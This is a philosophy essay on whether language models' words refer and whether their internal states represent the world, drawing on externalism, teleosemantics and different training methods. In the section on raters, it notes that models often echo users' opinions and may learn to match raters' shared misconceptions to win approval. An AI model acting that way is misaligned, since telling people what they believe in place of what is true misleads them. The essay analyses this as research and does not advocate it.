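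Hilary Putnam made a similar point in 1975 about words for kinds of things. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms. A few people know how to tell the trees apart, and everyone else relies on them, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the two populations had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Their words still referred to different liquids, because each population had learned and used the word around the liquid on its own planet.

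Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to beliefs in 1979. In his example, a man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. It seems that he had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There his belief would have been about a different condition, and it would have been true. So what a person believes depends partly on how other people use a word when he defers to them about its meaning.

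Philosophers call these views externalist because they make reference or content depend on facts outside the individual. Kripke's and Putnam's examples mainly concern what a person's words refer to, while Burge's concerns the thoughts those words express.

### A model as one more link

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of enriched uranium. Most people know of it only through testimony, but they can still think and talk about it. So people can refer to a thing without having had contact with it. This is right, but the example shows only that a single word can refer through testimony alone, and Harnad's objection was about a whole vocabulary.

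Mandelkern and Linzen offer a more general argument. They imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to form the sentence about Peano. The ants' pattern does not refer to anyone, whereas Luke's text message does. They think Luke's message refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. His knowledge can't explain the difference, since he knows almost nothing about Peano. A model that learns from the sentence Luke read might belong to that community too.

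This gives them a reply to Bender and Koller. Even if a word's form does not determine what it refers to, the words in a training set are more than bare forms, since each has a history that connects it to its referent. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke, who wrongly thinks his use of "Peano" traces back to the man who proved incompleteness.

They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link to the outside is a screen that shows him text and sends messages based on his brainwaves. If he learned to chat competently, most people would say that he could refer to Peano. Izzy is isolated like a text-trained model, but he has a human mind. Readers who accept that he refers may be relying on that, so the case is weaker evidence that the model can refer than it appears to be.

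Mandelkern and Linzen claim that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and that its lack of experience with apples or mathematicians does not matter. They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they take a model's ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it belongs to such a community. That evidence is weak, because Bender and Koller designed their octopus to converse in an ordinary way without belonging to one.

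Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not settle what it refers to. Putnam's story explains why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ around when people on Earth learned the word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Wherever there was water there was oxygen, so the word's history connects it to both.

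It does not obviously help to say that "water" refers to whatever chemists apply the word to in pure samples, because experts use it differently for different purposes. A chemist topping up a warm bath that keeps a reaction at a steady temperature will accept ordinary water, while one measuring the effects of different isotopes will mean something stricter. A bare causal history does not determine which of these uses count.

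Ostertag is right that a word's causal history includes too much to determine what the word refers to, much as a frog's neural state has both flies and bees among its causes. However, the same problem arises for people, and their word "water" still refers to water. Whatever settles which cause a word refers to could have done so before any model existed. A newcomer to the practice does not need to settle it again, just as Luke does not need to decide which of the things near Peano's cradle got the name. The question is therefore whether a model can take over a reference that people have already fixed.

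### Does joining the chain take an intention?

Kripke added a condition to his account of the chain. A person who receives a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he heard it from. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, his later uses of the name do not refer to the emperor, although the emperor is part of the reason he uses it. Ostertag considers this condition essential to Kripke's theory. If that is right, models can borrow reference only if they have intentions of the right kind.

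The condition can demand a lot of a speaker or very little. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a version that requires a speaker to think about her speech community and decide to follow it, since small children refer to things without doing so. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs some implicit intention to use the word as others do. Luke has such an intention and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do. They also warn against requiring more of a model than of a child.

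Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes for the sake of argument that models have no intentions and tries to show that their words refer anyway. He distinguishes between learning a name and using it later. People mostly use names automatically, without intending each time to follow their teachers. He therefore argues that for later uses it is enough that the speaker does not intend to depart from what she learned, a condition that a system without intentions easily meets.

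Learning the name is harder, because the learner has to do something to ensure that her future use will continue the use of those before her. People do this by forming an intention. Koch thinks that a model's design does the same job, because training makes the model use words as the training text uses them. Kripke wanted to exclude the aardvark, and developers have excluded it by building a system that doesn't make such departures. (Koch grants that someone could train a model to depart from ordinary usage on purpose.)

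This works if the intention Kripke requires serves only to keep usage continuous. But it may also make the learner someone who *uses* the name, rather than something that merely reproduces it. A photocopier preserves usage better than any model, yet nobody thinks it belongs to the speech community. Koch could reply that the names on a photocopy still refer. They do, and he is defending only what he calls semantic reference, the reference of the words themselves, not any act of referring by the model. But the photocopier shows that we learn little about a system from the fact that its words refer.

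Intending to use a name as others do does not always preserve its reference. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, though he meant to follow local usage, and it now refers to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information people associate with it. Koch argues that models' words can also refer on theories like this one. But the information Evans had in mind consisted of beliefs, so anyone who applies his theory to models has to explain what in a model plays the role of those beliefs.

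Jessica Pepp drops the condition. According to Millière and Buckner's summary of Pepp (2025), *Reference without intentions in large language models*, she draws on cases of involuntary reference and on the competence of young children to conclude that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. In the abstract of a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she says that words can get meaning both from the beliefs and intentions of the person producing them and from the language itself, whatever that person has in mind. Human speech has meaning from both sources. On her view, a model's output has meaning only from the language, which makes it different from human speech but doesn't make its meaning an illusion.

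Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reply in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the language often leaves the meaning open. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a cricket bat, and everyone who hears her assumes she means that. Intuitively, she has still said something false, because she was talking about the animal. Her intention settles which "bat" she used, even though her listeners reasonably interpret her differently.

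They allow for an exception. If Sita overhears the sentence and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, the speaker's intention determines what she reports. A model usually has no single earlier speaker to rely on, because its training text mentions both kinds of bat and its own sentence may be new.

A state inside the model might instead determine which of two identically spelled words it is producing. A model's vector for "bat" changes with the context, as its vector for "bank" does, so the model may be in one state when it is about to write about caves and in another when it is about to write about cricket. The causal history of the word could then determine what it refers to. The state would need only text content, since it only has to distinguish two words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably object that picking a word is not the same as meaning something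 by it, and they argue that even unambiguous words need intentions to have a meaning on a given occasion. But ambiguity alone does not show that models' words can't refer.

The dispute over intentions is partly about how much a speaker has to do to refer. Models' words refer if mechanical repetition is enough, but if a speaker has to mean something by a name, it is uncertain whether models' words refer. More detail about the causal chain won't settle that question.

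### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject much of what the two sides share. As internalists, they explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They argue that people refer to things by using words, and that the words themselves do not refer. Luke's message and the ants' trail look the same, but we treat Luke's as being about Peano because we assume that somebody meant something by it.

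They also doubt that Kripke's account covers much of the language. It may suit "Peano" and "water", but it is hard to say what object the history of "democracy" would lead back to. Other words depend on the speaker's situation. "Here" normally refers to where the speaker is, and a model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. These examples are a good reason not to generalise from names to everything a model writes, but they don't weaken the argument about names, and probably don't weaken the one about coconuts.

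They also object that models process tokens, which may not be the kind of thing that can have a causal history. One tokeniser, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This doesn't seem to matter, because a typesetter who handles a name one letter at a time still prints the name, even though the letters needn't refer to anything.

Baggio and Murphy also think it obvious that we would draw no philosophical conclusion from a fluent model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. A follower of Kripke agrees, because the trails have no history connecting them to Peano, so the model would have no reference to borrow. The case therefore supports the externalists' claim that the origin of the training data matters, and that two models could write the same sentences while only one produced words that refer.

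Baggio and Murphy replace reference with aboutness. On their view, if an AI system summarises research on electrons, its text is about whatever the same text would be about if a person had written it. They keep aboutness because people need to be able to call the summary true or false. This is a sensible way to treat outputs, but it makes the subject matter of those outputs depend on what human writers would mean. A text-content theorist could accept all of this.

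### Libraries, and names that no one has used before

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a model is a cultural technology like a printing press or a photocopier, and its output has meaning because it comes from text that people used to mean something. Similarly, a library contains a lot of information about Shakespeare, but no one thinks the library itself refers to him.

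Models write new sentences, which makes it harder to see how their words could get their reference from human speakers. Lederman and Mahowald start with a much simpler program, which chooses each word according to how often it follows the last few words in some collection of text. If the program prints "Shakespeare", that is because people wrote the name in the collection, and the printed word gets its reference from theirs. Lederman and Mahowald defend a similar view of modern models. As Mandelkern and Linzen describe this view, models' words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data is intelligible, even though the models do not belong to our speech community.

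Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for bibliotechnism themselves. Models, unlike photocopiers, seem able to introduce new names for new things. Suppose that a model draws a castle out of typed characters, says it will call the left-hand tower "Orrin", and then writes that Orrin is taller than the gatehouse. Nobody has used the name for that tower before, so the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference.

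They consider explaining such cases by attributing intentions to the model after all. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. It need not be conscious or have any particular internal state. On this view, the model intends to call the tower "Orrin" if that intention would explain well what it goes on to write. Pepp suggests a less demanding explanation, that the model has a basic capacity to have a particular object in mind, without full beliefs or intentions.

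New names are a difficulty for anyone who thinks that *all* of a model's reference comes from copying, but they help a defender of world content less than they may seem to. The tower is made of characters in the model's own output, so a state that tracks it is tracking text. If a user describes an unnamed cove and the model proposes a name for it, the name might refer to the cove through the description, which is one way Kripke allowed people to fix a name's reference. But the words of the description would already have to refer, so the new name would still depend on borrowed reference. It would also be unclear whether the model or the user had named the cove.

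### From a word that refers to a state that represents

Even if Koch and Pepp are right that the word "coconut" in a model's output refers to coconuts, it does not follow that any state inside the model is about them. A printing press can print a true sentence about coconuts without representing them internally. Conversely, an animal can have a state that is about something without producing any words. A toad's brain, for example, may represent prey.

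The theory of reference chains itself makes this gap hard to close. Cappelen and Dever, who later revise Kripke's account to suit AI, stress in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that on his kind of view, a symbol's reference does not depend on how a network's calculations use the symbol. This makes it easier to show that the output refers, because it can do so however strange the calculations are. But for the same reason, the argument gives us no information about the calculations. A model could produce "coconut" using states that are only about word order, and the word would still refer.

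An activation doesn't always inherit the reference of the word that caused it. For example, a state in a model might register that "coconut" has seven letters. That state is about the word, even though the word itself refers to coconuts. An activation also isn't a link in Kripke's chain in the way that the printed word might be, because no one has ever given an activation to another speaker as a name for something.

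Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies, against Koch, that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication. He thinks its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false because of what its designers intended. A thermometer's reading is about the air for much the same reason. This may be a good account of the outputs, but it gives them derived content, whereas the dispute over internal states concerns underived content. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, also criticizes Koch's use of the causal theory as needlessly controversial. If outputs can be meaningful on several such accounts, their meaningfulness is poor evidence for any particular account of the model's internal states.

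Burge's version of externalism comes closer to what a defender of world content needs, since it concerns beliefs. Patrick Butlin applied it to AI in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He argued that a pure language model cannot represent concrete objects, because it performs only linguistic tasks. A chatbot may be different, because if its task is to help someone book a table, its success depends on restaurants as well as words. Butlin thought such a system could have the concepts people express in language without perceiving the world, because it could share them with its users, as Burge's patient shares the concept of arthritis with his doctor.

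Butlin's distinction between pure language models and chatbots still makes sense, but it now applies more to stages in building a single system than to two kinds of system. A base model fits his description of a pure language model, while the fine-tuned and often tool-using systems that most people use fit his description of a chatbot or go beyond it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, also treats plain models and chatbots trained on feedback as separate cases when he sorts the positions in this debate.

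Both halves of Butlin's argument need more support, however. The claim about pure language models commits the redescription fallacy unless we add a theory on which a system's tasks limit what its states can be about. A chatbot that people train to give answers they like may have the task of being right about restaurants, or merely of pleasing its raters. It is also unclear whether a chatbot defers in Burge's sense. Burge's patient accepts the doctor's correction because he was trying to talk about arthritis all along and thinks the doctor knows better. A chatbot that gives way to a plainly mistaken user produces similar words but shows no sign of taking into account who the expert is.

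### Perceiving the world through language

Ruth Millikan's account of understanding would connect the two conclusions more directly. In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) and other works, she argues that understanding what someone says is a way of perceiving what they are talking about. You can find out that it is raining by seeing the rain, hearing it on the roof, or hearing someone say so. In each case, something that carries information about the rain affects your senses, and you come to represent the rain. You don't usually first form a belief about the sound on the roof or the speaker's words and then infer the weather from it.

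People find this odd because a speaker stands between the hearer and the rain, but seeing can also involve intermediaries. When a football fan watches a match on television, cameras, cables and a director's choices stand between her and the players, yet it is still natural to say that she sees a goal. We can usually also see where a thing is relative to our own bodies, which we often can't learn from a sentence, but the fan can't learn it from the television either.

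On this account, a link that runs through human speakers is no more of a barrier to representing the world than light is. The castaway's letter lets its reader perceive that there are coconuts on the north beach. The word "coconut" refers to coconuts, and it stays in use partly because it makes hearers represent coconuts. If a model understood the letter as a person does, its state would be about coconuts for the same reason that the person's is. The reference of the word and the content of the state would then be linked.

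On Millikan's account, though, the hearer must recognise when different signs concern the same thing, so that what he reads about coconuts and what he sees of them add to a single body of knowledge. He must also keep track of where the signs come from, because "Jane" refers to different people in different families, and someone who mixes up two Janes will combine facts about different people. Models appear to do something like this with text, for example when they distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

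Millikan also holds that a person can have a concept of something entirely through language, without being able to recognise the thing itself. A lack of senses would therefore not rule out any particular concept. But the people in her examples have bodies and get many of their other concepts through perception. Her examples therefore do not answer Harnad's question of whether someone could get all their concepts through language.

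Millikan's most demanding condition is that the hearer must *use* what he takes in. A hungry islander who reads in a castaway's letter that there are coconuts on the north beach may walk there, but he will eat only if the letter is true. His representation is useful to him because it matches the beach. For Millikan, what a state represents depends on its function, and in particular on what must be true for the processes that use the state to succeed in the normal way. A base model that reads the same letter has to predict the next token. If the castaway lied, there are no coconuts, but the next word of her letter is the same, so the model's prediction is no worse.

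## Does training give internal states the job of tracking the world?

Millikan's condition comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function. On these theories, a language model's states can be about the world if training gave them the job of tracking it. Developers now train the same model in several ways that reward different things, so whether its states have that job may depend on the kind of training.

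### The frog and the fly

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping, not the noise, kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Philosophers call this the selected-effects account of function. On this account, something can have a function it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a man whose pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin but can't because of internal damage.

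The brain state that makes a frog snap at small dark things moving past its eyes can fail in a similar way. Frogs still have this state because those things were often flies, which fed their ancestors. If the state's function is to occur when there is a fly, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a bee, however often this happens. In a laboratory where an experimenter flicks only pellets past the frog, the state would be wrong every time, even though it correlated perfectly with pellets.

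The leading versions of teleosemantics disagree about what the frog's state represents. Millikan looks at how the animal uses the state. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, explains Millikan's approach with monkey alarm calls. Monkeys run up into the trees when they hear a leopard call and look up when they hear an eagle call. Millikan calls the monkey that gives the call the producer and the monkeys that respond the consumers. The leopard call is about leopards because running up a tree is the right response to a leopard. In a frog, the consumer is whatever controls the tongue, and a snap helps the frog only if it catches food, so on Millikan's view the state represents food.

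Neander instead holds that a state represents what it has the function of being caused by. In the frog, this is a set of visible features, so on her view the state represents something small, dark and moving. A pellet fits that description, so a frog that snaps at one has represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

Nicholas Shea starts from the task the animal performs. On his view, a state represents a thing if the animal exploits a correlation or correspondence between the two, and doing so explains its success at the task. As Williams describes it, frogs have kept snapping because the small dark things they snapped at tended to be flies, or at least nutritious, so a snap at a pellet is a failure. Shea also allows functions to come from sources other than natural selection, since a habit can persist because it keeps an individual alive or because feedback reinforces it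 during learning. Learning is the most useful of these sources for language models, which have no ancestors in the ordinary sense and do not need to eat to survive.

Function also helps with the distality problem, at least on Millikan's and Shea's accounts. The frog's state correlates more closely with the pattern of light on its retina than with the fly. But snapping fed the frog when there was a fly, and the pattern was useful only because flies usually produced it. The fly explains why snapping succeeded, which makes it the better candidate for the state's content.

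We can try the same test on the chain from the coconut to the activation. We look for cases where one link is present without another, and ask which of the two success depended on. For a language model, success means whatever its training rewarded.

### Two conditions for world content

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their case for world content on theories of this kind. In their 2026 version, a state must meet two conditions. It must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state *because* it carried that information, and so made carrying it the state's function.

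Their biological example is a set of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution favoured these neurons because they carry information about edges that helps animals to act, for instance by finding food. The neurons also respond when a person looks at Kanizsa's triangle, an arrangement of notched discs in which people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. Because the neurons' function is to detect edges, this response is a mistake about edges and not a correct response to notched discs.

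A model can meet the first condition fairly easily, since its states can carry information about coconuts through human reports. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the second is much harder to meet, because a model's most immediate task is predicting tokens. They call this its *proximate* function and distinguish it from the *ultimate* functions that prediction may serve, such as solving a problem or describing the world accurately. A state could acquire a function that involves the world by helping the model perform one of these ultimate functions.

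Their main argument is that when developers fine-tune a model to give accurate answers, the internal states that persist do so partly because they carry information that accuracy requires. They also argue, more tentatively, that next-token prediction alone can be enough in domains with strict rules. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes the 2023 preprint as relying on fine-tuning and on tasks that a user sets in the prompt. The later version also develops a separate argument from prediction itself.

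Because the second condition concerns history, two identical models can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It would give the same answers, but they hold that its states would represent nothing, because nothing had selected them. They add that even a brief period of further training would begin to change this. Many people will find it hard to accept that the untrained model's states represent nothing, but the conclusion is difficult to avoid if a state's history determines what counts as its success or failure. In that case, nobody can tell what a model's states represent by inspecting its weights alone.

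### Warsaw or Kraków?

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that finished training before the move still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but correct if its task is to continue the text as people would. Following Shea, Williams looks to the model's training to decide which task it has.

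In next-token prediction, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Imagine that training continues after the move, and that 95 texts out of 100 still have "Warsaw" in this sentence while 5 have "Kraków". The average loss is then

L = −0.95 log p(Warsaw) − 0.05 log p(Kraków)

The training loss is lowest when the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 95% and "Kraków" 5%, and it doesn't depend on where the government sits. Williams concludes that pre-training gives a model the task of producing probable text, so confidently answering "Kraków" would be an error at that task.

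He thinks human feedback changes this. When raters compare answers for honesty and helpfulness, they mark down a false answer *because* it is false, so its falsity helps explain why the model stops giving it. Coelho Mollo and Millière use a simplified case in which judges rank answers only by how true they are. On both accounts, a model with this history has the task of being accurate, so the answer "Warsaw" becomes an error as soon as the capital moves.

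Since 2025, developers have also relied heavily on rewards that a program assigns by checking the model's output. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model partly on mathematics problems, where a simple rule compared the model's final answer with a known one, and on programming problems, where a computer ran the model's code against a set of tests. Running a program is an event in a computer, not a fact about words, so a state that helps the model anticipate the result can reasonably be said to be about more than text. An answer key, however, is only another text, and if someone wrote it before the move, the program would keep rewarding "Warsaw".

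Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, with rewards from Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The reward doesn't depend on human opinion about whether the proof works, though people still choose the axioms and may state the wrong theorem. However, this training doesn't give an internal state the function of tracking Polish politics, because proof checking has nothing to do with Polish politics.

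Some training scores a model's predictions against what happens. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a language model on questions from a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events. One standard penalty for such forecasts is (p − o)², where p is the model's stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If Poland's parliament meets in Kraków next month instead of Warsaw, a model that gave Warsaw a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.81, and one that gave it 10% gets 0.01. The penalty depends on where parliament meets, even if every newspaper's style guide still lists Warsaw as the seat of parliament. A person usually has to report the outcome to the scoring program, so a human-mediated link remains, but it is short and easy to check.

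In 2026 the leading developers use many of these methods on the same model. They also train models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and earn a reward if, for example, a program they have repaired passes its tests. (Some robots learn from whether their movements succeed, which raises further questions about bodies and cameras.)

| Kind of training | What the feedback depends on directly | Which answer is the error after the move |
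|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | What people write | "Kraków" |
| Raters who prefer true answers | What the raters believe | "Warsaw" if the function is accuracy; "Kraków" if it is to match raters who have not heard the news |
| A program with an old answer key | What the key contains | "Warsaw" if the function is accuracy; "Kraków" if it is to match the key |
| A proof checker | Whether a proof follows the rules | Neither, since it has no bearing on capitals |
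| Forecasts scored against events | Where parliament meets | "Warsaw" |

### Do raters reward truth or agreement?

The argument that fine-tuning gives a model's internal states content about the world depends on how we describe what raters do. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning shifts them towards representing the *beliefs* people express in text and ratings.

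Williams's own reasoning gives this objection some support. He argues that pre-training doesn't give a model the task of being accurate, because the training process would not detect that a probable sentence was false. But raters who all think that the capital is still Warsaw won't notice the error either. If the argument shows that pre-training is only about text, it seems to show also that fine-tuning is only about what raters believe.

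Cojocariu objects that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from the people who rate the model. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post, Wojciech Kryszak made a related point about PID controllers, simple devices that keep something like an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers tune these devices until they work well, and there too a human judges the success. Kryszak asked what makes a language model different.

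The best reply, I think many defenders would agree, comes from animal breeding.

Shepherds choose which sheepdogs to breed, so a sheepdog's abilities depend on what past shepherds thought of its ancestors. We don't conclude that the dog's perceptions are about shepherds' opinions. The shepherds approved of a dog because the sheep ended up in the pen, so the sheep explain both the approval and the dog's success. Similarly, a rater who checks an answer in an atlas approves of it because it is true. Her belief is the last step before the reward, but that doesn't mean the model's internal state is about her belief, just as the frog's state isn't about the pattern of light on its retina.

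The comparison also helps answer the objection that a model's content is borrowed from people. People's judgements shaped the sheepdog, but the dog doesn't need anyone to interpret its perceptions. A state can therefore have underived content even if people helped bring it about. Kryszak's controller is a harder case, because an engineer designs it to have a state that stands for temperature. Nobody designs a language model's states one by one, although people do choose what to reward.

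*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the more demanding objection that nothing guarantees that a model represents the world, because people can alter both the training text and the ratings as they like. This is true, but representation doesn't require a guarantee. An experimenter could also breed frogs on pellets for a thousand generations, but an internal state's function depends on what selection actually favoured.

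Some dogs, however, are bred for looks that show judges like, and human ratings can shape models in a similar way. A rater who can't check an answer may reward one that sounds confident or agrees with her, and models do often echo their users' opinions. The job of a state that helps a model please such a rater seems more to be winning approval, like a show dog's coat, than tracking the world, like a sheepdog's eye for sheep.

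How raters go wrong determines which of these is favoured by training. Suppose raters judge 100 questions and are each wrong about 10 of them. If each rater makes her own mistakes at random, a model can't predict them, so its best strategy is to give true answers, which win approval about 90% of the time. If all the raters share the same 10 mistakes, true answers still win approval 90% of the time, but answers that match the raters' beliefs win it every time. Training will then favour matching the raters if the model can learn what they believe. It probably can, because common misconceptions appear in a lot of text.

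The objection is therefore strong when raters share a misconception and fairly weak when their mistakes are independent. If all the islanders think that coconut milk cures fever, their ratings will not give a model's state the function of tracking what the milk does. But independent raters agree that Warsaw was the capital of Poland mostly because it was, which helps explain why they approved the answer. A state with that history could have the function of tracking the capital. "Warsaw" would then be an error after the capital moved, even if every rater still approved of it, just as a frog in the pellet laboratory is wrong every time.

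### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, and some of them leave more descendants than others. Training usually works on a single model. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

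Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L rises as the weight w increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The algorithm adjusts one model repeatedly, which looks more like a teacher correcting a pupil's handwriting than like evolution, because it doesn't produce rival models and keep the best one.

Many teleosemanticists, however, accept looser kinds of selection. Dretske held that conditioning can give states their functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson argues that it can be enough for some items to last longer than others, even if none reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of teleosemantic theories. In their preprint, they claim specifically that training meets the selection requirement.

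The looser notion needs some limit, since hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, but nobody thinks that their hardness has a function. The case for functions is stronger for a model's weights, because the training algorithm measures what each one contributes and adjusts it accordingly. Developers usually also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the updates that reduce the loss keep restoring its size. What the weight does for the model therefore helps explain why it persists, as the selected-effects account requires.

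Reinforcement learning comes closer to ordinary selection. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares the reward for each one with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

If one answer out of four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer therefore gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. This training does involve rival variants, and the more successful ones have a greater effect on the weights.

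In next-token prediction, by contrast, the training text supplies the right token, whether or not the model has ever produced it. Shea's theory can probably count both this and reinforcement learning as selection, since it includes learning from feedback. Someone who thinks that functions require trial and error could accept that reinforcement learning gives internal states functions and deny that next-token prediction does. But it would be strange if a child's states could acquire functions when she guesses and gets a reward, but not when someone shows her the right answer.

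### From the whole model to its parts

Even if training gives a model the function of answering accurately, it doesn't follow that any particular state inside it has the function of tracking Poland's capital. A heart and a kidney both help keep an animal alive, but they have different jobs. Similarly, a state might improve a model's accuracy by making it answer "I don't know" more often, or by registering which words usually go together.

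Training affects internal states, since gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), fine-tuning made the states that researchers interpret as a model's beliefs more accurate. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition requires that training kept a state *because* it carried information about those facts, and a state can become more accurate without meeting that condition.

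Williams shows that a model's training task does not settle what its internal states have the function of tracking. A model trained only to predict text may need to write like someone who is bad at geography. It could do this by starting from an internal state that registers the real capitals and then adjusting its answer away from the truth. That state might have the function of tracking capitals, even though the model's task concerns only text. Equally, a model trained to be accurate could rely entirely on states that track which words people put together.

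Grindrod raises a different worry about fine-tuning. He finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a language model has content, when pre-training already accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content.

Their reply seems right, and evolution has repurposed existing parts in a similar way. The ancestors of penguins had forelimbs for flying, but a penguin's flippers no longer have that function. On versions of the selected-effects account that base function on *recent* selection, fine-tuning could likewise give a new function to a state that pre-training built for predicting text. Pre-training may often produce states suitable for this. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman and colleagues, 2025) found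 that models' own internal judgements of truth could be useful for training them to be more accurate, and that the gains carried over to three subject areas.

However, Grindrod's worry may still apply to many of a model's states, because raters see answers about only a small part of what the model learned in pre-training. They may never compare two answers about the capital of Mongolia, for example. Millikan's example of a chameleon suggests a possible solution. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism whose function is to match its surroundings. When a chameleon sits on a leaf of a colour that no chameleon has met before, its new pattern still has the function of matching that leaf, because that mechanism produced it. If fine-tuning selected a general mechanism for retrieving facts, the state for Mongolia's capital could get its function in the same way. If the model instead relies on thousands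 of separate associations between words, most of them would keep whatever functions pre-training gave them.

### Can prediction alone be enough?

A state about the world can help a model even if it only ever predicts text. Imagine that two people write independently about whether there is a coconut on the north beach. As before, there is a 50% chance of a coconut, and each writer is right 80% of the time. If the first says yes, the probability of a coconut rises to 80%. The probability that the second writer will also say yes is then

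0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model can reach the right prediction by estimating whether there is a coconut and then working out what the second writer would say. It could also learn the 68% figure directly, as a fact about how such reports co-occur. But if many later texts depend on the same coconut, estimating its presence once and reusing the result is more efficient.

In the Warsaw case, Williams is right that pre-training does not penalise a model for predicting "Warsaw" where people still write it. But railway timetables, hotel adverts and reports of protests would gradually change as the government settled in Kraków, and a model that had picked up on the move would predict those texts better. It could still write "Warsaw" where people do, while an internal state registered that the government was in Kraków.

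If the second writer copies the first, the probability of another yes rises to 100%, and a model that bases its prediction on the coconut will do worse than one that accounts for the copying. Since copying and shared beliefs are common, next-token prediction often rewards a model for tracking what people say. It may also reward tracking the world, but there is no general reason to expect that reward to be stronger.

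Coelho Mollo and Millière's stronger examples are board games. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, so keeping track of the board is an efficient way for a model to predict legal moves from lists of past moves. Experiments on the game of Othello suggest that some models do this. The rules are exact, every game in a clean training set obeys them, and a mistake doesn't become legal because many players make it. There is therefore a good case that, in board games, training a model to predict moves selects an internal state for tracking the position.

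It is less clear that such a state has *world* content. If a program generated the games, there was never a physical board, and anyone can calculate the position from the list of moves. A state that tracks the position might only be tracking a complicated property of the text. When people play on a physical board, the position can differ from the record. If a scribe writes down the wrong square for a knight, the later moves will still follow the real board, and a model that works out where the knight must be will predict them better than one that relies on the record. If the games contain no such errors, the board and the record always match, so training cannot favour tracking one over the other.

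## Do images bring a model closer to the world than words do?

A photograph of the chessboard would show where the knight stood, whatever the scribe had written down. Training models on images as well as text is attractive because a camera records what is in front of it, including things that nobody noticed or wrote down. Researchers often call models that take images "grounded" for this reason alone. But whether a model's states come to have the function of carrying this extra information depends on how developers train the model.

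### A photograph, a drawing and a caption

Suppose the castaway mistakes a brown stone on the north beach for a coconut. If she wrote a caption, made a drawing or took a photograph, her mistake would affect each one differently.

| What happens | Photograph | Drawing | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes a stone for a coconut | Shows the stone | Probably shows a coconut | Contains the word "coconut" |
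| She overlooks a crab next to it | Shows the crab, if it is in the frame | Shows no crab | Mentions no crab |
| She wants to deceive people | She has to stage or edit the picture | She can draw what she likes | She can write what she likes |

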